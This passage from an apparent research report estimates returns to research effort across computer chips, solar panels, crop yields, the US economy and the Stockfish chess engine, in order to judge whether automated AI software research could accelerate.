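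His data also show a decline in r after 2008. If r had stayed at 7.1, R&D growth of 5.4% would have raised FLOP per dollar by 38% a year, but it rose by 23% a year. Slower research growth explains only part of the slowdown in the growth of FLOP per dollar. In his forecasting model, Davidson assumes that r will keep falling towards zero as chips approach physical limits.

### The price record

Three data points are weak evidence for a 48-year trend, but economists have much more detailed price series. William Nordhaus's *The Progress of Computing* goes back to the mechanical calculators that took over office arithmetic in the late nineteenth century. Coyle and Hampton's *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023) explains his method and extends the record to 2022.

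Nordhaus rated each machine by how many standardised operations it performed per second, converting all word lengths to 32 bits. He then calculated what an hour of the machine's time cost its owner, assuming a real interest rate of 10% a year, depreciation of 10% a year and 2,000 hours of use. By this measure, the cost of a computation fell about 10,000-fold between 1990 and 2010.

Coyle and Hampton measured the performance of central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, using test programs drawn from real applications. They then matched the scores to retail prices. For GPUs they used Epoch AI's data on 470 chips. They report rates of price decline in base-10 logarithms, which are easy to misread. Their figure of 14.2% a year for GPUs before 2015 means that computing per dollar rose 39% a year. The table converts their rates into doubling times and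 adds a newer Epoch AI series on the AI chips sold each quarter.

| Series | Period | Time for computing per dollar to double |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, computers | 1990–2010 | 1.5 years |
| Coyle and Hampton, CPUs | 2000–2005 | 1.5 years |
| Coyle and Hampton, CPUs | 2005–2015 | 3.4 years |
| Coyle and Hampton, CPUs | 2015–2022 | 21 years |
| Coyle and Hampton, GPUs | 2006–2015 | 2.1 years |
| Coyle and Hampton, GPUs | 2015–2022 | 3.7 years |
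| Epoch AI, AI chips sold | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |

CPU improvement slowed partly because of heat. Until about 2004, engineers could double the number of transistors on a chip without increasing its power consumption. When that stopped, clock speeds stalled, and designers put several processor cores on each chip instead. Extra cores help a computer do many tasks at once but often barely speed up a single task.

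The 21-year figure exaggerates the slowdown because it averages four benchmarks, and on one of them the cost of computing rose after 2015. Demand from AI and scientific computing may have pushed up the price of chips suited to that benchmark. The other three benchmarks together imply a doubling time of a little under eight years.

If cumulative R&D grew by 5.4% a year throughout, GPU prices imply an r of about 6.1 for 2006–2015 and 3.5 for 2015–2022. CPU prices imply only 0.6 for 2015–2022. Coyle and Hampton also combined the two kinds of chip under different assumptions about how much computing had moved to GPUs. For 2015–2022, r is 0.8 if GPUs reach 5% of the total by 2022, and 2.5 if they reach 45%, following their share of the world's fastest supercomputers. It is 3.5 if they reach 50% with a different path of adoption.

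Over these years, r was high only for users who could move their work to GPUs. Davidson's long-run figure of 7 covers computing as a whole, including the gains from replacing one kind of machine with another. Returns can diminish much more steeply for a single design.

### Why the figures may be too high

Eth and Davidson cite the two estimates in their Forethought report but add that both might be somewhat too high. One possible reason is that several industries contribute to each AI chip. NVIDIA designs GPUs, but TSMC manufactures them with machines from suppliers such as ASML. An estimate based on NVIDIA's research alone would include progress that other companies paid for.

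As with research from other fields, however, leaving out suppliers' research raises r only if it grew faster than the research counted. According to Davidson, NVIDIA's real R&D spending grew by 14% a year from 2005 to 2021, while TSMC's grew by only 4–5%. Dividing the 28% growth in GPU performance per dollar by NVIDIA's 14% gives an r of 2.0, and adding TSMC's research would raise that figure. Adding ASML's would change it less, because ASML's R&D grew by 17% a year between 2016 and 2021, close to NVIDIA's 19% over the same period.

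Davidson's series already includes equipment makers, but it also includes a lot of research with little connection to GPUs, which is the strongest reason to think that the GPU estimate is too high. NVIDIA spent about $4 billion on R&D in 2021, out of about $70 billion for the semiconductor industry. If the research relevant to GPUs grew by 10% a year, a rate between the industry's and NVIDIA's, r would be 2.8 instead of 5.2.

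Davidson thinks a narrow count of AI-chip research may suit short periods, when designers are adapting existing manufacturing processes to AI. Over longer periods, progress also depends on electronics and materials science. He puts global R&D on computing and electronics at about $400 billion a year, several times the total for semiconductors.

Production volume is another possible source of bias. Davidson attributes every gain in FLOP per dollar to R&D, but a company that sells more chips can spread the cost of a design over more units, and manufacturers become more efficient with practice. If a quarter of the gains, measured in doublings, came from volume, r would fall from 6.7 to 5.0 for computing as a whole and from 5.2 to 3.9 for GPUs. The true share can't be estimated from these data, because production and research grew together.

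Chip prices also depend on competition. Coyle and Hampton found that the price of rented computing in the UK fell fastest around the end of 2013, when a new supplier entered the market. Profit margins can instead raise prices. In Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as NVIDIA's GB300, but the price used for Google's chip is an estimate of what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the price of NVIDIA's chip includes NVIDIA's relatively high margin. If margins rose over a period, an r based on sale prices would understate technical progress.

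### Shorter numbers and specialised circuits

Chips can do more operations per second if each number uses fewer bits. Neural networks often work well enough at lower precision, so AI developers have moved to shorter formats. In a series that only counted operations, this change would appear as better hardware. If AI chips went from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers and therefore performed four times as many operations, GPU output would gain two doublings, and Davidson's 5.2 would become 6.8.

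His GPU estimate avoids this problem because the performance data use 32-bit arithmetic throughout. Coyle and Hampton chose the same format and note that price trends are similar at other precisions. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) also uses 32-bit performance and warns that the real speed of AI training may be higher. It counts only the purchase price, not electricity or cooling.

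Epoch AI's newer series adjusts for number formats by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operand. A chip that performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. This removes the gain that comes only from using shorter formats, but it may understate the benefit to an AI developer whose model works as well with 8 bits as with 16.

Specialised circuits are harder to adjust for. Much of the computation in neural networks is matrix multiplication, and chipmakers have added circuits dedicated to it. Epoch AI calculates that NVIDIA's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016 but performs about 200 times as well, making it about 37 times as cost-effective. The GB300 relies heavily on dedicated matrix circuits, which the P100 lacked.

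Engineers had to invent these circuits, so the gains belong in an estimate of returns to R&D. But chips can switch from general-purpose to specialised arithmetic only once. An r measured during that transition may overstate later returns, and it is of little use for estimating returns on chips for other work. Epoch's scores also use peak speeds from specification sheets, which real programs may not reach if memory or network connections limit them.

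### AI chips since 2023

For its newer series, Epoch AI adds up the performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter and divides the total by the money spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. The data cover 24 kinds of chip. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%.

Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, a new generation of NVIDIA chips. Chips bought in 2025 delivered 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. The three-year trend therefore depends mostly on one change of generation, and data ending in mid-2024 would have shown little progress.

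Davidson's R&D figures stop in 2022, so estimating r for these years requires an assumption about later budgets. For the industry as a whole, this assumption has a modest effect, because three years of spending are small compared with everything spent before. Davidson estimates that cumulative R&D grew by about 6% a year in the early 2020s. Over the next three years, it would have grown by 5.9% a year if annual budgets grew by 5% a year, and by 7.0% if they grew by 17%, the pace he expects once governments and companies recognise the economic value of advanced AI.

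Epoch's 49% is equivalent to a continuous rate of 40%, so r would be 6.7 under the first assumption and 5.7 under the second. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold between the first and last quarters, and using only those two quarters lowers the estimates to 5.6 and 4.7. Three of the four estimates are above Davidson's 5.2 and the lowest is somewhat below it, so prices don't clearly show whether the industry-wide r has changed. The estimates are also weak evidence that r has recovered from the 3.5 estimated for 2015–2022, because the newer series weights chips by sales and measures performance differently.

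A narrow count is much more sensitive to recent budgets. If research on AI chips continued to grow at 19% a year, NVIDIA's rate before 2021, r would be about 2.1, close to the 2.0 for the earlier period. It would fall to 1 only if that research grew at 40% a year.

### What hardware implies for software

Forethought uses the hardware figures to check whether an r of several is plausible for AI software, since it would put software in the same range as computer hardware. The comparison is fair, though limited. Even if we assume a starting stock of only five years' worth of research and attribute a quarter of the gains to production volume, the long-run r for computing is about 4.3. For GPUs, r is 1.5 using NVIDIA's R&D growth and the same deduction for volume. Returns well above 1 can therefore last for decades, even in a field whose research budget has grown to tens of billions of dollars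 a year.

As in the transistor data, however, researchers and their equipment improved together throughout these 48 years, so the hardware record can't show how far returns would fall if the number of AI researchers grew while their computers stayed the same. The threshold of r = 1 applies to that case.

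## Solar panels, crops and the US economy

Each doubling of cumulative research has come with several doublings of efficiency in chips and computing, but with much less than one doubling in American farming and in the US economy as a whole. Solar panels are another common comparison, although the solar data relate cost to production instead of research. In all these cases, the technology improved fairly steadily as the effort behind it grew at a fairly steady rate, so the data can't easily show that one caused the other.

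### From a learning rate to an exponent

The experience curve is also known as Wright's law, after Theodore Paul Wright, who published a study of aircraft costs in 1936. The learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls with each doubling of cumulative production. It is roughly 20% for solar panels.

If C is unit cost and Q is cumulative production, the law is

C = c · Q^(−w)

where c is a constant. Doubling Q multiplies cost by 2^(−w). For a learning rate of 20%, 2^(−w) must be 0.8, so w = −log₂(0.8), or about 0.32. The number of panels a dollar buys then doubles 0.32 times for each doubling of cumulative production, and halving the cost takes an 8.6-fold increase in production.

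An exponent of 0.32 doesn't imply that r is far below 1, because it is measured per doubling of production, and production of a new product can grow much faster than the research behind it. Suppose cumulative production of panels grows by 30% a year and cumulative research by 10%. Production then doubles three times for each doubling of research, and if research caused the whole fall in cost, r is 0.97. As Forethought notes, R&D spending on solar panels and transistors rose exponentially along with production. Their experience curves are therefore better evidence for a power law in research than most, but r can't be calculated from the learning rate alone.

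### Production or the passage of time

The main rival to Wright's law is a generalised version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year whatever happens to production. The two are not necessarily incompatible, as *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) points out. If production grows exponentially at a rate g, cumulative production eventually grows at the same rate. Substituting Q = Q₀e^(gt) into Wright's law gives

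C = c · Q₀^(−w) · e^(−wgt)

which is an exponential fall in cost at the rate wg. With w = 0.32 and production growing by 25% a year, cost falls by 8% a year. An analyst who plots cost against time gets a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and so does one who plots it against cumulative production.

The laws make different predictions only when production departs from its trend. Suppose solar panel output grows by 25% a year for a long time and then stays constant. When growth stops, cumulative output equals four years of production at the current rate, so eight more years of production triple it. Wright's law predicts that cost falls by 30% over those eight years, while the time trend predicts a fall of 47%.

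Even a perfect experience curve doesn't show that production lowers cost. Suppose panels got 8% cheaper every year for reasons unrelated to production, and buyers responded to each 1% fall in price by buying about 3% more. Production would then grow by about 25% a year, and the data would still show a learning rate of 20%.

Nagy and colleagues (2013) compared the two laws by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date with only the data available then and checking the forecast against what happened. According to the summary quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), Wright's law produced the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) focused on Moore's law, the time trend, and applied it to 53 technologies. In its model, the logarithm of cost changes by a fixed average amount each year plus a random shock,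 and the shocks in successive years are correlated. The model predicts how forecast errors should grow with the length of the forecast. Once rescaled, errors from very different technologies fit the same distribution.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) applies a similar method to Wright's law and finds that the law only slightly outperformed the time trend. When one forecast was too high, the other usually was too, and by a similar amount. Wright's law seemed to have a small advantage at the longest horizons, but there were few forecasts that long.

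These tests support using past trends to forecast costs. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen to costs if production or research doubled while everything else stayed the same. If cost follows a random walk with a downward drift, as in Farmer and Lafond's model, the logarithm of cost will correlate strongly with the logarithm of almost anything that grows steadily.

### Separating research from production

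To separate the two influences, energy economists use a two-factor experience curve, which adds cumulative research, R, to Wright's law:

C = c · Q^(−w) · R^(−s)

Here s is the return to research when production stays fixed. The equation is hard to estimate because industries that sell more also tend to spend more on research. In the earlier example, where production grows by 30% a year and research by 10%, cost falls by about 9.7% a year. Any pair of exponents for which 30w + 10s = 9.7 fits this equally well. For example, w could be 0.32 and s zero, which would mean research contributed nothing, or w could be 0.2 and s 0.37, or w could be zero and s 0.97, which would mean production contributed nothing.

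Choosing between these pairs requires a period in which production changed for reasons unrelated to cost. More years of the same steady growth would not help. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) uses the Second World War as such a period. The US government ordered military equipment because it was fighting a war, so demand did not depend on falling prices, and production of many items rose and fell too abruptly to resemble a time trend. The paper attributes the fall in costs about equally to production experience and to a time trend that did not depend on it.

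The wartime share of one half is larger than the quarter assumed earlier for how much production volume contributed to cheaper computing. Applying it to GPUs would lower Davidson's r from 5.2 to 2.6. But that share is probably too high for chips, because wartime factories mostly repeated a design as fast as they could, while chip companies keep replacing theirs. The remaining half doesn't measure research alone, since a time trend includes every influence that improves steadily, such as cheaper materials.

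Production is an imperfect stand-in for research. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), Wright considered only better manufacturing of a fixed design, not improvements from new designs. Ford's Model T is a similar case, and its cost followed Wright's law quite well for a time. Solar panels have improved through both better manufacturing and new designs. Making more panels gives a factory practice, but copying a program costs almost nothing and teaches its developers nothing about writing a better one. So the solar exponent of 0.32 can't be used as an estimate for software, though the power law itself may still apply.

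### Crop yields

Agriculture has actual research data. Bloom and colleagues studied US yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, measured as the harvest per acre planted. Yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, an average growth rate of about 1.5% a year. Because bad weather and pests can ruin a single harvest, the researchers smoothed each series and then calculated growth over the following five years.

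They measured research effort by adding public and private US research spending on each crop and dividing the total by the graduate wage. The narrow count includes only seed research, such as cross-breeding and genetic modification to increase yields or insect resistance. The broad count adds research on crop protection and maintenance, such as developing herbicides and pesticides. Neither includes research on farm machinery, management or the handling of crops after harvest.

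Yield growth slowed for some crops and sped up for others, so the growth-ratio estimate is not ideal. Bloom and colleagues instead used research productivity, which is the growth rate of yields divided by effort. Under the Jones law with λ = 1, research productivity equals θ·A^(−β), so it falls β times as fast as yields rise. For corn, research productivity by the narrow count fell by 9.9% a year while yields rose by about 1.4%, which makes β about 7.2 and r about 0.14. The table gives their values of β for 1969–2009, the r that each implies, and the growth-ratio estimate.

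| Crop and research counted | Rise in effort | β | r = 1/β | Growth-ratio r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn, seeds only | 23-fold | 7.2 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 5.3-fold | 4.5 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Soybeans, seeds only | 23-fold | 6.3 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Soybeans, with crop protection | 7.3-fold | 3.8 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Cotton, seeds only | 10.6-fold | 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1.7-fold | −0.9 | none | about 1 |
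| Wheat, seeds only | 6.1-fold | 6.8 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Wheat, with crop protection | 2.0-fold | 3.7 | 0.27 | 0.5 |

Almost every estimate is far below 1. The exception is cotton, whose yield growth nearly tripled over the period while research (including crop protection) rose only 1.7-fold, so research productivity increased. Taken at face value, the negative β means cotton became easier to improve as yields rose, and the formula r = 1/β no longer applies. More likely, something other than the counted research raised yields, or the growth rates at the start and end of the series are unreliable. Farmers' choices about fertiliser and other inputs also affect yields.

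The low values don't depend much on how much research had accumulated before 1969. The growth-ratio estimate for corn seeds implicitly assumes a stock equal to about 13 years of research at the 1969 level. If the true stock were 100 years' worth, r would rise from 0.18 to only about 0.4.

### The quality of the crop research data

The research series look more detailed than they are. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) report in *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that they had annual totals for private research, but knew how seed research was divided among crops in only eight years between 1960 and 2001. They interpolated linearly between those years. They had no breakdown by crop for private crop protection research, so they estimated one by averaging three related measures, including each crop's share of pesticide sales.

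For public seed research before 1993, they had spending figures only for 1969 and 1984. These came from a different source from the later data. In 1997, the one year both sources covered, the newer figures were about 60% of the older ones, so they scaled the older figures down to match. If the two sources differed less in 1969, public research started from a higher level and rose by less, but a change of this size has little effect on r. Because of the interpolation, the series is mostly straight lines, so it can't show whether yields responded when research sped up or slowed down, which an analyst would need to know to establish cause.

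Conclusions about corn research depend heavily on how research effort is measured. The OECD describes US agricultural research as roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year. From this, some critics of Bloom and colleagues conclude that ideas for improving corn are not getting harder to find.

As with transistors, the choice between absolute and percentage gains doesn't affect r, but the claim that research was constant does. The Jones law with λ = 1 is dA/dt = θ·A^(1−β)·I. If both I and dA/dt are constant, A^(1−β) must be constant too, so β and r are both 1. The same corn harvests therefore give an r of 1 with a constant count of all agricultural research, and 0.14 to 0.22 with a rising count of research aimed at corn yields. The narrower counts are closer to the work that raises yields, but corn breeders also benefit from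 general agricultural research, so the best estimate may lie between the two.

The agricultural economists Alston and Pardey (2022) also criticise the timing in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* Bloom and colleagues divide each year's productivity growth by the number of researchers in the same year, but Alston and Pardey argue that research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises productivity over many later years and gradually loses value. They doubt that a fall in researchers' productivity explains the slowdown in productivity growth.

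This criticism doesn't change r if growth is steady. If research takes fifteen years to reach the fields, the relevant effort series is shifted by fifteen years but grows at the same rate. A constant rate of depreciation doesn't affect the ratio of the two growth rates either. But corn yield growth more than halved over the period. Bloom and colleagues' formula counts the entire slowdown as ideas getting harder to find, when part of it could reflect slower research growth decades earlier. Removing the slowdown from the calculation gives the growth-ratio figures, which for corn are somewhat higher but still no more than a third.

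Yields also leave out improvements that save labour or machinery. For agriculture as a whole, Bloom and colleagues used total factor productivity, which includes them. With GDP per person as the wage deflator, they got a β of 1.5 for US research in 1970–2007 and 2.8 for global research in 1980–2010, so r is about 0.67 and 0.36, both well below 1. Counting global research may be more appropriate, because American farmers can use varieties and methods developed abroad.

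### The productivity of the US economy

A field can run out of good ideas while new fields keep emerging, as electricity did after steam power and semiconductors did later. If new approaches to AI similarly replaced exhausted ones, the returns to research within any one approach would understate the returns for AI as a whole. Economy-wide data partly address this concern because they include the gains from new fields.

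Bloom and colleagues measured output by total factor productivity and effort by investment in "intellectual property products", again divided by the graduate wage. Most of this investment is R&D, but it also covers software, books, music and films. By this measure, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while research productivity fell 41-fold. The rise in effort explains most of the fall, and slower productivity growth explains the rest, a factor of less than two.

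The 2017 working paper gives a β of 3.4, and the published version gives about 3.1. With λ = 1, the published figure implies an r of about 0.32, so cumulative research must rise almost ninefold for productivity to double. The match with the solar exponent is a coincidence, since r is based on the amount of research and the solar exponent on the number of panels.

The estimate of β also depends on the wage series. If the wage of a skilled worker of fixed ability grew 1% a year faster than the graduate average, research effort grew more slowly and β falls to 2.5. Dividing by GDP per person instead of wages gives 2.6. Either adjustment raises r to about 0.4.

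Data on individual companies give higher values of r. For listed US companies observed over three decades, Bloom and colleagues report a β of 1.1 when sales measure output, 0.9 for stock-market value and 1.8 for employment. The corresponding values of r are 0.9, 1.1 and 0.6. But a company can increase its sales by taking customers from a rival, which doesn't improve the industry's technology. The main sample also includes only decades in which a company grew, on the reasoning that shrinkage doesn't come from innovation. This excludes many firms whose research failed to produce growth, and may overstate the returns.

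### Sixty-seven years and three observations

Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the economy-wide data for 1948–2014. Productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, so the growth-ratio estimate is 0.27. They then tried to estimate β and λ separately, without assuming that λ is 1.

Linear regression was unsuitable because US productivity sometimes fell, for example between 1976 and 1983, so β and λ were estimated by maximum likelihood. The best fit had β = 5.42 (standard error 2.51) and λ = 1.33 (standard error 0.82), which gives an r of 0.245. Given its standard error, λ could plausibly be anywhere from zero to almost 3.

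These errors are large because productivity and research effort rose together, with a correlation of 0.974, a problem called collinearity. A higher λ should speed up progress as effort grows, while a higher β should slow it down as productivity grows. When both series rise in step, these effects cancel, so a high λ with a high β fits about as well as a low λ with a low β. At an r of 0.25, the data can barely distinguish λ = 0.5 and β = 2 from λ = 1.5 and β = 6.

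By the rule given earlier, the effective number of observations is the actual number multiplied by 1 − 0.974², or about 0.05. Sixty-seven years of data therefore provide about as much information for separating β from λ as three independent observations. Recording productivity monthly instead of yearly would not solve this, because the monthly series would follow the same trends.

Evidence from outside the series could help to estimate λ. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves, which found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs. That suggests λ is well below 1, and the best fit of 1.33 is only weak evidence against this. With r held at 0.25, a lower λ implies a proportionally lower β.

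Collinearity affects the estimate of r much less, provided that research has some positive effect. Erdil and colleagues repeated their fit on 100 resampled versions of the data. In the 94 versions where λ was positive, the median r was 0.251, with a standard error of 0.056. In the other six, λ was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. With those included, the standard error of r rose to 17.4. They explain that it should be infinite, since r is a ratio whose denominator can come close to zero.

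The data also fail the minimum test that Erdil and colleagues propose for a measure of research effort, which is to rule out λ = 0. When they compared the fitted model with one in which research has no influence on productivity, the p-value was 0.13. This means that if research had no influence, random fluctuations would produce at least this much apparent support for it about 13% of the time. The resampled fits gave a somewhat stronger result, about 6%, but researchers usually require less than 5%.

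The test could easily miss a large effect because there is so little independent variation, so a failed test is not evidence that research is useless. There are also good historical reasons to think that research raises productivity. The economy-wide r of 0.25 or 0.32 depends on those reasons, because the data alone don't establish the link. Erdil and colleagues think the result strengthens Guzey and colleagues' complaint that the research measures in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" are poorly justified.

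The statistical errors also don't cover mistakes in measuring productivity, which economists can only infer from a model of how labour and capital produce output. For China between 1978 and 2004, Erdil and colleagues cite one estimate of productivity growth of 3.6% a year and another close to zero. The estimates differ mainly because economists disagree about the size of the Chinese economy in 1978. US data are less controversial, but r still depends on how much growth an economist attributes to education or to a better allocation of workers.

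### Low returns as a warning for software

For forecasts of AI, the low values are most useful as a warning against assuming high returns. Researchers and investors move into fields where progress is fast, and forecasters look for analogies among fields that have already progressed far, so both groups tend to focus on technologies with unusually high returns. AI software may be in a period of unusually high returns now, and its returns could later fall towards those of an average field.

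The historical cases don't show that such a fall is inevitable or would come soon. Transistor counts kept doubling at a steady rate for more than four decades while research effort grew steadily. Forethought sees no good reason to expect the first systems that can automate AI research to be close to the physical limits on AI software. Such systems will probably use far more computation in training than a human brain uses as a person grows up, which suggests large gains would still be possible.

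National productivity is also measured on a different scale from AI research labour, so 0.32 can't be compared directly with the threshold of 1, but it is close to the 0.31 used in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. If r for AI software, measured on the AI research labour scale, were as low as the economy-wide estimates, automated research on fixed hardware would slow down almost immediately. If the first doubling took one month, the next two would take about four and 19 months at an r of 0.32, or eight and 64 months at 0.25.

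## The chess engine Stockfish

Computer chess has an unusually detailed research record. Stockfish is a free chess program that volunteers improve in small steps, and its developers publish the strength of successive versions and the experiments behind them. Erdil and colleagues used this record to estimate r at 0.825, slightly below the threshold of 1. The growth-ratio estimate from the same data is 2.4.

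### From playing strength to computing time

Elo ratings measure the strength of chess players and programs from the results of their games. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%. Extra thinking time also makes a program stronger, so a gain in rating can be expressed as the extra time an older version would need to play equally well. Erdil and colleagues convert a gain of ΔE points into an efficiency factor of

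exp(ΔE/143)

so 100 points equal roughly a doubling of computing time. By this measure, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year. This is runtime efficiency, the kind that the model behind the threshold concerns, which makes chess a closer match than data on training efficiency.

The constant of 143 comes from experiments in which the developers made the program slightly faster. Stockfish's *Useful data* reports that a 1% speedup adds 1.43 points when each side has a minute for the game plus 0.6 seconds per move. Compounding many such steps gives the formula. The developers recommend their figure only for speedups below about 5%, whereas ten years of growth at a continuously compounded rate of 55% a year produce a gain of about 245-fold.

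### Tests as research effort

Erdil and colleagues measure research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, a platform where volunteers lend their computers to play games between a modified Stockfish and the current version. A major contributor to Stockfish recommended this measure to them. The 30-day average of daily tests grew by 23% a year.

Under the procedure in Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, a developer changes one thing in the code and submits the change for testing in games of ten seconds per side plus a tenth of a second per move. Fishtest plays games until the result is statistically clear. If the change passes, the developer submits it again for the one-minute games, and if it passes those, other developers review it.

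Tests are a rather uneven measure of effort. A successful idea needs at least two tests, while a bad one may need only one, and some tests take far more games than others. A test of a change to a single constant counts as much as a test of a whole new neural network. Still, the count is available for every day, and it includes failed ideas, which a count of published improvements would miss.

### Fitting a law with random jumps

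Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of efficiency and daily data on tests, which let them estimate β and λ separately by maximum likelihood. They turned the Jones law into a random process by treating I^λ/A^β as the speed of a clock. The clock runs faster when developers run more tests, and slower as the engine becomes harder to improve. On average, progress is proportional to the time elapsed on this clock, but luck makes the actual gain larger or smaller.

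To fit the process, a computer starts with trial values for β and λ and for the average pace and randomness of progress. For each pair of consecutive efficiency measurements, it calculates how far the clock advanced and how probable the observed gain was over that much clock time. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole record. The computer then adjusts the values to maximize that likelihood.

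The result depends on the distribution assumed for luck in the process. In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a neural network for judging positions, in place of formulas experts had written by hand. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports a gain of more than 80 points on Fishtest. If luck followed a bell curve, a jump this large would be almost impossible, and fitting it could distort the estimates of β and λ. Erdil and colleagues therefore used a family of distributions that includes the bell curve but also allows occasional large upward jumps. Even so, jumps like the one in 2020 are uncommon in simulations of the fitted process.

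The best fit has β = 0.476 and λ = 0.392, so each doubling of efficiency slows further progress by 28%, while doubling the number of tests speeds it up by only 31%. The standard errors, again estimated by bootstrapping (resampling the data 100 times), are 0.066 for β, 0.079 for λ and 0.15 for r. They are much smaller than those for the US productivity data because the number of tests and efficiency did not rise as closely together.

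An r of 0.825 is a little over one standard error below the threshold of 1, so the true value could be above it. Epoch AI calls the result "some weak evidence" against accelerating progress, if AI research resembles work on chess engines. If these values of β and λ are right, and AI systems supply all the effort on fixed hardware, each doubling of efficiency would take only about 6% longer than the last.

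### Evidence that effort matters

Erdil and colleagues compared their model of Stockfish with one in which λ is zero, so that the number of tests has no effect on progress. They could reject the zero-λ model (p = 0.004), which they could not do with the US productivity data (p = 0.13).

They also checked whether the number of tests helps to predict data that the model has not seen. They fitted both versions to the first 80% of the record and calculated how probable each made the remaining 20%. The version that used the number of tests did better by 2.79 nats (units of natural log-probability), which means that it gave the remaining data about 16 times the probability that the other version did. Spread over roughly 51 measurements, however, this is only about 6% more probability for each.

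The 80% split deliberately puts the 2020 jump in the data used for fitting. If the jump had fallen in the final part, both versions would have been fitted to give jumps almost no probability, and the comparison would mostly have shown which version happened to give the 2020 jump a higher probability.

### Why the growth ratio gives 2.4

The ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth equals r only if both have settled into steady growth, so the observed ratio of 2.4 (55% divided by 23%) can differ from r. With an r of 0.825, effort growing by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. In the fitted model, the observed 55% growth was therefore temporary, while the engine was still far below the level that so much testing could eventually support.

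In a smooth version of the fitted law, without luck, the temporary part of efficiency growth would have to be large. For efficiency to grow by an average of 55% a year over ten years while tests increase by 23% a year, its growth would have to start at about 165% a year and fall to 30%. It would then continue falling towards 19%. After allowing for duplication, the stock of earlier research would be equal to about 1.3 years of research at the starting rate, whereas the growth-ratio estimate assumes about eleven years. A stock of 1.3 years seems low for a field with decades of earlier work, unless little of that work was comparable to testing on Fishtest.

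Stockfish's progress did not slow smoothly either. The developers' measurements include a series of very fast games covering versions 7 to 15. Combined with release dates from the Computer Chess Index (2026), these results show that the engine gained about 57 points a year from version 7 in January 2016 to version 11 in January 2020. Version 12, the first with the neural network, gained another 174 points. After this jump, the engine gained about 137 points a year until version 15 in April 2022. Progress was also more than twice as fast after the jump as before it in games that began from other sets of opening positions.

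With λ at 0.392, the number of tests would have to have risen about ninefold for more testing alone to explain such an acceleration, and by even more given the growing difficulty of improving the engine. The neural network more likely made new easy improvements available. The Jones law can't represent this, because it makes difficulty depend only on the level of efficiency already reached. In a fit of the law, the extra gains can only be counted as luck or as the result of effort. So the unreliability of the growth-ratio estimate here doesn't show that 0.825 is close to the truth.

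### Effort that follows progress

The events of 2020 also raise the problem of reverse causation. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the number of ideas and code changes rose significantly after Stockfish adopted the neural network. If a discovery makes an engine easier to improve, it can both speed up progress and attract more developers. The fit would then attribute to the additional tests gains that came partly from the discovery, and its estimates of λ and r would be too high.

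The bias can also go the other way. If developers run more tests when improvements are hard to find, testing will be heaviest when progress is slow, and the estimate of λ will be too low. Erdil and colleagues do not correct for either bias, and they warn that these biases could overturn their finding that effort has a significant effect.

Economists usually deal with reverse causation by finding an instrument, something that changes effort but has no other connection to progress. Suppose a company between projects lent Fishtest thousands of idle processors for three months. If Stockfish then improved unusually quickly, the additional tests would be the likely reason. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument but found none that had enough data and was clearly more believable than assuming no reverse causation.

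Testing very likely has some effect on Stockfish's progress. Many changes to the engine are worth only a point or two, which nobody could detect without playing a very large number of games. When the Stockfish developers released version 17.1, they described reliable testing resources as key to the engine's progress. The value of r depends directly on how much faster progress becomes when the number of tests doubles, which remains uncertain.

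### People, computers and borrowed ideas

The number of tests reflects the supply of computers as well as the work of developers. According to the Stockfish developers, Fishtest could run on tens of thousands of processor cores by the release of version 16 in 2023. All tests share this capacity, so the Stockfish guide asks contributors not to run too many at once. If the number of developers doubled while the number of computers stayed the same, developers would submit more ideas, but Fishtest could not play more games. The estimated r therefore describes what happens when ideas and the computing capacity to test them grow together.

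The count also omits work outside Fishtest. The type of neural network that Stockfish adopted in 2020 came from programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Stockfish's networks also learn from positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, a separate chess engine. The Stockfish developers report that version 18 used a training system that can handle more than 100 billion such evaluations. The count includes neither the work of developing Leela nor the computing used to produce its evaluations.

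If this outside effort grew faster than the number of tests, as seems likely after 2020, total effort grew faster than the data show, and the estimate of r is too high. The essay *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* raises a related concern about knowledge that engines gain through heavy computation, for example by playing huge numbers of games. Counting this knowledge as software progress could significantly overstate the returns to human research. A trained network is part of the program, but its strength comes partly from the computing power used to train it.

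### How much computing time a rating point is worth

Errors in the efficiency measure could have a larger effect. If a different conversion turned the same rating gains into twice as many doublings of efficiency, r would also double. Checks of the conversion against the Stockfish developers' data give widely varying results.

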